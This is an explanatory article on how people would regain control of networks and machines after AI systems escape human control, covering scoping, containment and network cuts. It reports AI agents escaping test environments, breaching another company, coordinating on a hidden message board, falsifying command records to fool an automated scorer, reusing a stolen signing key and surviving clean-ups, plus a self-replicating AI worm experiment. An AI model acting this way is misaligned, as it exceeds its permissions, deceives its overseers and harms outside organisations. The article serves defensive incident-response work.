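# Recovering control of digital infrastructure after a loss of control by AI systems

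## What it means to lose and regain control of digital infrastructure

Digital infrastructure is the computers, networks, accounts and software that organisations and governments use to run everything from payrolls to power grids. Its owners lose control of part of it when somebody else can command a machine against their wishes. Criminals often do this by breaking into a company and locking its files, and the company then spends days or weeks getting its systems back. A small, recent literature examines what recovery would involve if the intruder were an AI system acting outside anyone's control, perhaps on a very large number of machines. People could cut network connections, switch off the computers that run the AI system, cancel passwords and keys, wipe and rebuild machines, use defensive software against the intruder, and restart services in a careful order. Nobody has attempted a recovery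 from a large AI takeover, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary cyber incidents, and only some of it applies to an AI takeover.

### Definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system (or several of them) any longer, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot giving an unwanted answer does not qualify. The report focuses on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the measures meant to restrain it, rather than on what it calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

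*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, uses a wider definition. It covers any event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that their developers or users did not intend, however hard they would be to stop. Vermeer calls the system responsible for such an event a rogue AI, whatever its motives. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This intrusion arguably fits Vermeer's definition, but it does not fit the stricter one, because OpenAI still ran the computers on which the agents depended and could stop them.

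Other definitions fall in between. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves open how much effort or harm regaining it could involve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of control as a matter of degree and reserves its Level 5 for when corrective measures no longer work.

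The Safety Report's definition has an advantage for studying recovery because it includes how difficult it is to regain control. Gruetzemacher (2026) builds on this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He argues that people need a response plan for scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly, but that such a plan is by definition useless where regaining control is impossible. In those cases, he argues, only work done beforehand can help, by moving the scenario into the "extremely costly" class. One example is fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

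### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents like the one in July could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", which is a large group of hijacked devices controlled remotely. Amodei put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the longer extracts in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he grants that the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought it was a mistake to attribute it to one company, because similar though milder incidents had happened across the industry,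 including at Anthropic.

Many security specialists interpreted the summer's events differently. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face intrusion negligence and did not see it as a case of super-capable AI going rogue. The Associated Press reported both responses in a story that Business Standard published as *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026).

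Their objection is a good one, but it concerns only the cause of the incidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* accepts most of it, arguing that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion and that OpenAI did not use them. It adds that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and that the agents so far have been bad at hiding their traces. The cause matters less for recovering machines than for assigning blame, because an AI system that got out through carelessness still has to be removed from every machine it reached.

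People in the security industry also disagree about the forecast itself. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls the malicious swarm "far-fetched". Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel replies, in effect, that taking over the internet machine by machine is unnecessary, because taking over a few widely used software providers would be enough for global impact. His view has some support from the events of 2024, when a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world with no attacker involved.

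The research reviews are cautious. In February 2026, before the July intrusion, the Safety Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, still found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it took this as grounds for continued monitoring. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is far more worried. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he sees "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The takeover he describes is much larger than a botnet. AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than one private citizen could stop the US military.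 He offers no model behind the estimate and describes any number as subjective opinion.

By November, the worry had spread to ordinary breakdowns. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the Homeland Security Secretary relayed an acquaintance's theory that superintelligence was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists the causes the organisations themselves gave: a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

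Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that the question to ask is "what 'take over' means operationally". That question has a fairly exact answer for a single machine.

### The layers at which someone controls a machine

Control of a computer comes in layers, and different people or programs can hold different ones.

| Layer | What it consists of | What its holder can do |
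|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | The machine itself, its disks and its power supply | Switch it off, open it, replace parts |
| Firmware | Small programs stored on the machine's own chips, which start before everything else | Decide what starts next, and alter it on the way |
| Operating system | Windows, macOS, Linux and the like | Read files and keystrokes, run or hide other programs |
| Accounts | User names, passwords and the digital tokens that prove a login | Do whatever the account's owner may do, often from any machine |
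| Network | Cables, routers and the systems that direct traffic | Block, watch or redirect connections |
| Control plane | The administrative system through which an operator commands many machines, such as a cloud console or a device-management server | Install software on every enrolled machine, or lock or wipe it |

An intruder might alter the firmware on an office laptop and, through it, the operating system. If a technician changes the employee's password, the altered operating system records the new one at the next login, and the intruder has the account again. If the technician then erases the disk and installs a clean operating system, the firmware runs first when the laptop restarts and changes the new system as it loads. The security software finds nothing wrong because it relies on that system for information about the machine. A clean operating system and a new password can keep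 the intruder out only after the technician opens the case and rewrites the firmware chip with a separate device, or replaces the laptop.

The rule for a single machine, then, is to work upwards from the lowest layer that the intruder may have reached. This is not enough if the intruder also commands part of the control plane, such as the device-management server. If the technician restores the laptop correctly and then reconnects it to that server, the server reinstalls the intruder's software within minutes, and the laptop accepts it because the company set it up to accept software from that server. In an office with a thousand laptops, the state of that server matters more than the state of any one laptop.

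An AI system that acts only through networks cannot open a case or pull out a plug. People normally start with physical control of the hardware, which is the main reason to think recovery is possible at all. But a company that rents its computers from a cloud provider depends on the provider's staff for physical access, and having physical possession of a computer does not unlock an encrypted disk. Later AI systems may also gain the ability to handle hardware themselves. Gruetzemacher counts autonomous robots among the infrastructure that an AI system would need to survive at global scale.

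### Keys, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

The technician also needs to check that the "clean" operating system really is clean, and can use cryptography to do so. A key is a long number that a computer uses to lock, unlock or sign data. Signing requires a pair of keys. The software's maker keeps the private key secret and publishes the matching public key. The maker uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string that depends on every bit of the file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since.

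That leaves the problem of knowing whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, person or machine. Checking the certificate's signature requires another key, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at a root of trust, a key or piece of hardware that a system trusts without further proof. In many laptops this is a key fixed in a chip at the factory. The chip checks the firmware's signature, the firmware checks the operating system's, and each stage starts the next only if the check passes.

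These checks let an owner return a machine to a known-good state, in which the owner can show that the software and settings are the intended ones. A signature shows who held the key, but not whether the software is harmless. If an AI system obtained a manufacturer's private key, software it signed would pass every check on every machine that relies on that manufacturer. The remedy is cryptographic revocation, in which the owner declares a key, certificate or token invalid so that other systems stop accepting it. This works only on systems that check for revocations. An intruder who holds the root of trust can make anything pass the checks in the chain above it.

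### Host machines and controlled machines

An AI system can run on a machine, called a host machine, or direct it from elsewhere, in which case it is called a controlled machine. A host machine needs the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and enough computing hardware to use them. A controlled machine takes commands from the AI system through malicious software or stolen credentials, without running the model.

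Controlled machines can be very cheap and very numerous, though cheap devices such as routers and doorbell cameras could not run a frontier model. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced joint action with Germany and Canada against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). Ten years earlier, the makers of the Mirai botnet had captured large numbers of such devices by trying just 64 combinations of factory-set user names and passwords.

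Comparatively few machines can host the strongest models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Business Standard, that such models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an AI swarm needs a model and computing power for as long as it operates, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch the activity and cut it off, and if it uses an openly available one, somebody has to pay for the computers.

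A developer's control over an AI system depends on whether the system could find other computers to run on by itself. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described how an agent might rent capacity from a cloud company, after which its developer could no longer unplug it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that such renting requires. But its chart of replication tasks shows models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the finding is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Thickstun's argument also applies only to the largest models, since smaller ones run on far more modest hardware.

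The distinction between hosts and machines under command determines which measures work on which machines. Switching off a data centre stops the models running in it, but millions of routers stay infected, and anyone who learns how can still send commands to the malicious software on them. Cleaning the routers doesn't stop the model from infecting them again. A copy of the weights can also sit unused on any disk large enough to hold it, on a machine that is neither a host nor under command, until a person or program loads it.

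### Containment, eradication and recovery

Security teams already have a standard sequence for handling incidents, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in the 2012 edition of its incident-handling guide, SP 800-61: prepare; detect and analyse; contain, eradicate and recover; then learn from the incident. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) replaced that edition and ties incident response to the agency's broader framework for managing cyber risk. The older terms remain in use, and Gruetzemacher applies them to AI.

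Containment means stopping the AI system from spreading or acting further, without yet removing it. For the laptop, that means unplugging the network cable and turning off the Wi-Fi. Eradication, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, means removing every copy of the AI system and every means of access it has, in this case the altered firmware, the operating system and the stolen password. Recovery means restoring the employee's files and services. Gruetzemacher insists on this order because lifting containment before eradication is complete returns everyone to the original situation. He expects eradication to be the hard part with an AI system that works against the responders, since it might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and resume when the restrictions ease.

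The sequence grew out of incidents that affected one organisation while the systems outside it still worked. The technician with the laptop can telephone the manufacturer, download a signed copy of the firmware and order a replacement by courier. All of this help comes from outside the compromised network. The telephone is an out-of-band channel, which is a way to communicate or send commands without going through that network. A wider loss of control leaves fewer of these channels available.

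### Three scales of recovery

When a loss of control is confined to one organisation, a single owner has authority over the machines, staff can usually reach them in person, and clean software and spare equipment come from outside the organisation. Nearly all practical experience of recovery comes from losses at this scale.

The digital infrastructure of a country, or of a sector such as hospitals or banking, has thousands of owners who share suppliers, cloud providers and network operators. A company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, while schools, hospitals and water-treatment plants may take years to patch their software, as the Associated Press noted in its September report. Somebody also needs the legal power to make owners act together.

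No one owns the whole internet. Independent operators run its networks under different laws, and a team that shuts down a host in one country may be unable to reach the next copy in another. Vermeer considers only cases on this global scale, in which an AI system has spread, or probably will spread, around the world and threatens human well-being and the continuity of the US government. He leaves out measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres because they are too local. He concludes that the existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective at the global scale. Dhamani doubts that anyone could seize the entire internet because control of it is so fragmented, and the same fragmentation would slow down anyone trying to clean it.

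## Finding out which machines and accounts an AI system holds

Before people can take machines back from an AI system, they have to find out which ones it holds. Security teams call this scoping. It produces a list of machines and accounts that people use to decide what to disconnect, which keys to cancel and which disks to wipe. If they leave a machine off the list, nobody cleans it, and the AI system can use it to retake the others.

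### What logs, traffic, accounts and bills can show

Responders rely mostly on records that computers already keep. The most detailed are logs, files in which programs record what they did and when, down to single logins and commands. An intruder who controls a machine's operating system can alter the logs stored on it, so careful organisations send a copy of each entry to a separate server. Records from routers and firewalls show which machines exchanged data, when and how much, and an intruder who has taken over a laptop can't easily falsify them. But encryption usually hides the content, and commands that pass through a popular website look much like ordinary browsing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 passed some of their commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, according to OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

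Account records show logins, new accounts and changes in permissions. They matter most when an AI system uses stolen credentials, because it may then control a machine without installing anything on it. Billing records help find host machines, since an unexplained rise in spending on the processors that run AI models may be the first sign of an unknown copy. But a copy on hardware the victim already owns won't show up in cloud bills.

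An intruder's activity is hard to tell from everyone else's. Rapid7, a security company, suggests looking for programs that read things they have no ordinary reason to read, such as a dataset-processing job that opens a store of passwords. This is a sensible way to look for an AI intruder, which might not use any tool that anyone has seen before, but it works only if someone has already established what a program normally does.

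### How responders build the list

Suppose a technician in an office with a thousand laptops notices one of them contacting an unfamiliar address every few minutes. She searches the network records for other machines that contacted the same address and finds six. One of the six has a program she doesn't recognise, and a search for that program turns up four more laptops and a server. The server's logs show an administrator's account logging in at three in the morning. She adds the account to her list of suspected machines and accounts, along with every machine it has logged in to since the intrusion began. She repeats the search with each new trace until a round of searches turns up nothing new.

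The investigator has to work back to the earliest trace of the intruder, because the way in stays open until somebody closes it. Any password or key stored on a compromised machine counts as stolen, even if no record shows anyone using it.

This procedure finds only machines that share a trace with one already on the list. If the intruder got in twice by unrelated routes, the technician may finish her search, clean everything on the list and never learn of the second route. A conventional worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) is easy to search for because it leaves much the same file everywhere. An AI system that writes new tools for each machine leaves fewer shared traces. Some machines will also have no usable records, because the owner deleted old logs or never kept any. The technician can't tell whether these machines are clean, so she has no basis for counting them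 as clean.

### How Hugging Face noticed and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. It processes uploaded datasets in isolated programs called workers. OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

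According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was using language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the break-in through the connection between several of them. It cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. Afterwards it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

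Hugging Face's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The company used AI models to analyze it in hours, when it would normally have expected the work to take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the security test they were trying to pass. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing credentials that it had no particular reason to think were stolen, a reasonable precaution in case the analysis had missed any.

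When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model had carried it out. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity in its research systems, but at first nothing linked this to Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

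Attribution took nine days from the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers, and it depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI being willing to compare their lists. Hugging Face could not see the host machines, and OpenAI had not been looking outside its own network for machines the agents controlled.

The number of attackers took longer to establish. Early accounts assumed one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), published when the true scale came out in late August. The higher figure comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages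 and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

Their work also shows how much a list depends on what people search for. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts (records of a single agent's reasoning and actions), which it had selected by looking for known steps of the intrusion. A later search for any agent that had used the message board returned 1,196. The two sets together held about 1,300 transcripts, so each search had missed some that the other found. They worked after the event, with help from the company that ran the agents and about $400,000 worth of free AI processing, and few victims of an intrusion would have any of these advantages.

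### Two clean-ups that left something behind

OpenAI had cleaned up after the same kind of agents two weeks earlier. Its agents worked in sealed test environments and fetched approved software from an internal server running a product called Artifactory. On 26 June some of them gained administrator rights on that server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to a security test that was using the server as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and it failed. Responders repairing it found an administrator account that no person had created and programs that the agents had installed.

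They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the replacement just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after it came online. By that evening they had a new message board.

The responders had dealt with the server and the flaws they knew about, but the models that had found those flaws were still running and found others. OpenAI says that the leaders of its response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Their list therefore left out the most important item, a group of agents working together to get out.

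The second failure came on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found the material for a signing key, together with code for using it. Earlier agents had left it in a part of the server's storage that anyone on the system could read. The new agents used it to produce valid administrator credentials as needed, so they did not need to keep any program running on the machine. A search for malicious software would not have found this way back in. Responders have to look for copies of keys wherever an intruder could have stored them, which in this incident included accounts with outside companies.

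They also have to check what other machines fetched from a compromised server. Earlier in July, agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in the server's store with a version of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine had loaded it. If one had, the agents would have gained control of that machine without breaking into it directly.

The clean-up that began on 20 July was much more thorough. In the first hours OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that they had used for messages. It began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed Artifactory from the test environment. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. Yet on 29 July staff found another version from that family still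 running on the company's own machines. They had overlooked it because it had so little traffic.

### Delays in other cases

The nine days in July seem short compared with the other known cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. A portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received its report in September.

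These delays have different causes. In the Medicare case, the company took about two months to find out, and better monitoring might have shortened that. Another month or so passed before the government heard. No detection tool would have shortened this second delay, during which the people who ran the portal may have had no reason to search their own systems.

Most of OpenAI's earlier delays also had human causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Around 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. People had read some of the relevant records, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had put them together.

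Ordinary criminals often shorten the delay themselves, because a gang that locks a company's files and demands money has to tell the company. An AI system with no interest in a ransom has no such reason to announce itself. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, had the impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

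### How far the search must reach if the AI system can copy itself

In July the models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so there was a known place to look for host machines. That advantage is lost if an AI system can copy itself elsewhere. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, created RepliBench, a set of evaluations that divides self-replication into its component tasks. The best models of the time could do many of these tasks, including copying model weights out of weakly protected systems. They had trouble keeping a copy running for long and, as in the Safety Report, passing identity checks. These results are also dated, so they are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

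In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm around a small, openly available model that runs on a single graphics processor. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines that they had seeded with common security flaws, and ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and put a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them. (The paper reports 73.8% instead of 70%, which matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws found, not by the 33 machines.) When the worm captured a machine with a suitable processor, it set up another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to these machines.

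The gap between the two averages means that in a typical run, the worm had elevated access to two or three machines that held no copy of it. Responders who searched only for copies would miss these machines, and the worm's access to them might still work.

The worm also spread through an average of about five generations of copies, and up to seven. The machine where somebody first notices it is therefore likely to be several steps from where it started, and responders would have to trace it both back to its source and forward to later copies. Stopping one host would not stop the others, which run independently. Because the worm uses no commercial AI service, no provider would have a record of its activity. Such records were among the best sources that investigators had in July.

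The worm's design gives responders a way to trace it. A camera that has to consult a model on another machine produces network traffic, and long exchanges between a camera and an office workstation are unusual. Following that traffic would lead responders from the controlled machines to the hosts running the model. The small test network was also full of planted flaws, which made it easier to overrun than a well-kept one. Even so, the worm reached most of it in a week, and some of the real intrusions went unnoticed or unreported for months.

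### Warning indicators

Responders would have an easier task if they started looking before an AI system had spread. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed in February 2026 to borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which draw up a list of signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. Its seven indicators are:

- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend
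- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift in the model's behaviour over time

The warning level, from 0 to 5, depends on where these behaviours appear and how often. At Level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in real use, and Level 3 includes a consistent pattern of such incidents. The criteria for Level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

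The July incident is hard to place on this scale because the levels are based on the assumption that a test environment contains the agents being tested, and this one did not. The incident began in a controlled test, which points to Level 1. But the agents acquired outside resources, coordinated with one another to get around human control, and gave a misleading description of at least one malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Those are arguably three indicators in one case, which belongs to Level 4, as does the measurable harm the incident did to another company.

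A warning of this kind can show people when to begin scoping, but not which machines to look at. Someone must also be responsible for acting on it, and OpenAI had no such person in May and June. The company now has AI systems monitor its models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after learning exactly what to look for.

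### Would an AI system that tried to hide take longer to find?

All these delays involved systems that, as far as anyone can tell, were not trying very hard to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step, and found very little reasoning about avoiding human investigators. Hundreds of agents also worked at once and crashed the server they depended on, which is how OpenAI discovered the compromise in early July. Responders would have had fewer such opportunities with an intruder that drew less attention.

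Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of concealing its activity, so their results don't show how well such a system could hide. Measured detection delays are also subject to a selection effect, because they come only from intrusions that somebody eventually found.

The claim that the agents weren't hiding is uncertain. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. If it did, the agents may have tried harder to hide than the investigation found.

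The agents developed a way to make the record of a command show something other than what had run, and at least 96 transcripts contain such false entries. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious trials aimed at fooling the automated scorer of the security test. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board for the investigation, agents also had administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they did not have the transcripts from that day to check.

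An AI system that hides by sending little traffic and avoiding noisy searches will probably spread more slowly, and it still needs computing power from somewhere. Much of the delay in 2026 also came from people who had evidence and misread it, so a better-organised company could have acted sooner against these same agents. Delays will probably be longer when an AI system hides, but nobody has the data to say how much longer. Responders should therefore give more weight to records that the AI system could not have reached, such as logs on a separate server or a provider's bills.

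Scoping works best in a single organisation with good records, and even there OpenAI needed more than one attempt. Across a country, thousands of owners would have to compare their lists as Hugging Face and OpenAI did, and many small organisations keep few logs. Home routers and cameras keep almost no logs, and their owners would not know how to read them. No one could complete such a list for the whole internet. If responders cannot establish which machines of a certain kind are clean, they have to treat all of them as held by the AI system. They then have far more machines to recover, but they no longer need to find out which ones the system holds.

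## Cutting network connections

Responders can disconnect a group of machines without knowing which ones the AI system controls, so a network cut is the natural first step while they are still finding out. But the less they know, the more machines they have to disconnect, including more that are clean. An employee whose laptop is disconnected might lose a day's work. When Iran cut itself off from the internet in 2026, the country lost tens of millions of dollars a day.

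### One machine, then one network

If the compromised laptop is in another city, the technician can't unplug its cable, but she can use the company's control plane to order the laptop's security software to refuse every connection except the one to her. This takes seconds, but it depends on software running on the compromised machine. An intruder who controls the operating system can block the order and send back a false confirmation. Switching off the network port that serves the laptop is safer because the port is on other equipment. Both methods leave the laptop on, which preserves its working memory for investigators.

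In December 2020 the US government ordered a cut of roughly this kind across its agencies. Russia's foreign intelligence service had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds Orion, a program many agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. *Emergency Directive 21-01*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), required agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. They could not put the underlying Windows machines back on the network until CISA told them to rebuild.

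The next larger measure is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and controlling what passes between them. CISA's later advice on the same incident, *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), describes how to do this. Firewalls should refuse every connection without a documented need. Office computers should contact one another as little as possible, and administrators should work from machines they use for nothing else. CISA also suggests "jailing" remote workers' laptops in small closed segments until someone has checked that the laptops have the latest fixes.

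Segmentation deliberately leaves some connections open, and an intruder can use those, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out through the internal software server. The equipment that enforces the boundary is another weak point. Gruetzemacher argues that automatic cut-offs should fail safe, so that the connection drops if something compromises the mechanism. This works well when a firewall crashes, but less well when an intruder quietly reprograms it, because nothing appears to have failed.

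### Taking an organisation offline

At some agencies, the Russian intruder had moved beyond Orion. It had bypassed multi-factor authentication (an extra check after a password, such as a code or token) and entered Microsoft's cloud services by compromising the systems that verify users' identities. CISA recommended that these agencies disconnect their whole networks from the internet for three to five days.

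The main reason was that nobody could be sure which accounts the intruder held. Someone who uses valid credentials and the network's own tools looks much like an employee at work. CISA advised these agencies to assume that the intruder had the highest level of administrative access unless they could confirm that all their account activity was harmless. Cleaning such a network one machine at a time doesn't work, because an intruder with one surviving administrator account can create more accounts while the responders are deleting the old ones. Disconnecting from the internet stopped the Russian operators from sending commands and gave the responders time to change everything.

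CISA set out the steps in a fixed order. Staff first agreed their plans over an out-of-band channel that the intruder could not read, and then cut the connection. They reset the account whose key underlies every login on a Windows network, waited for the change to reach the whole network, and reset it again. They removed known malicious software, checked the software on routers and other network devices against the manufacturer's values, rebuilt altered machines, and replaced passwords and keys. They then separated the office network from the cloud services, cleaned the cloud side, and restarted every server and workstation. Senior leaders decided when to reconnect. Machines inside the network had to stay on as much as possible throughout, or they would miss the changes.

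The one exception was that an agency could leave its clean machines connected if it could identify every compromised machine and account "authoritatively and comprehensively" and take them offline without affecting the rest. Good scoping can therefore spare an organisation several days offline.

CISA described the burden in terms of time and disruption, not money. It told agencies to work out beforehand which critical functions would suffer, and to expect a further 60 days of disruptive changes to the way administrators worked. The best-known money figure is a forecast from the first weeks of the response. CQ Roll Call's *Cleaning up SolarWinds hack may cost as much as $100 billion* (2021) forecast that American businesses and government agencies together might spend up to that amount on the entire clean-up, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of a few days offline.

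The results were also uncertain. *Cybersecurity* (2022), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that agencies were still working on their response in January 2022, 13 months after the first order to disconnect. According to SC Media, GAO said CISA's work had provided "a degree of confidence" that the intruder was gone, but the intruder might still have undetected access.

The comparison with an AI system holds only if the AI system also sends its commands from outside. The Russian operators were people working from another country, so cutting the network's outside connections left their software without instructions. A model running on a compromised machine inside the agency, as in Guan and colleagues' worm experiment, would keep working after the cut, and CISA's advice to keep machines switched on would give it several days to interfere with the clean-up. Responders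 would also need to segment the internal network, and to find any machine capable of hosting a model before they started changing passwords.

### Disconnecting a country

National shutdowns are the largest deliberate network cuts for which there is good evidence. How they work depends on how data travels between networks. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. Each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcements on, and routers use them to choose paths for data. When a network withdraws an announcement and no other path exists, routers can't deliver data to those addresses.

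A government can disconnect a country by making its network operators withdraw their routes. Egypt's government did this in January 2011, and the country became completely unreachable, according to Kentik, a company that measures internet traffic. The other method is to leave the route announcements in place and discard traffic at the border.

Iran mostly used the second method in 2026. It shut down the internet on 8 January, during mass protests, and eased the restrictions about two weeks later. It shut the internet down again on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked, and kept most of the population offline until late May. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) has the best measurements of both shutdowns, and puts the second at 86 days, counting from 1 March. Its measurements show that 80–88% of Iran's address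 blocks were still announced to the world while equipment inside Iran discarded the traffic.

The January shutdown took several hours to complete. At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, the company that runs Iran's international connections began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems (*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, 2026). Within minutes, Iranian networks were announcing 98.5% less IPv6 address space (Cloudflare, *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*, 2026). Most routes for the older system, IPv4, stayed up. Traffic was close to zero by 22:15 local time, about seven hours after the first withdrawals. Filterwatch (2026), which monitors internet restrictions in Iran, took the delay as a sign that the operation was planned and gave advance warning. Routing data is public, so an AI system watching it would have had the same warning, and about seven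 hours to move copies of itself or arrange other channels.

Iran kept its IPv4 routes so that it could choose who stayed online. Most people could reach only sites on the National Information Network, a domestic network of state-approved services, according to Doug Madory of Kentik in The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026). A few SIM cards on an approved list could still reach a handful of permitted sites. The authorities also granted wider access to favoured institutions, and later sold it to business owners and academics as Internet Pro. Some people used smuggled Starlink satellite terminals. Overall connectivity stayed at around 1–2% of capacity for weeks, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks in Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy* (2026).

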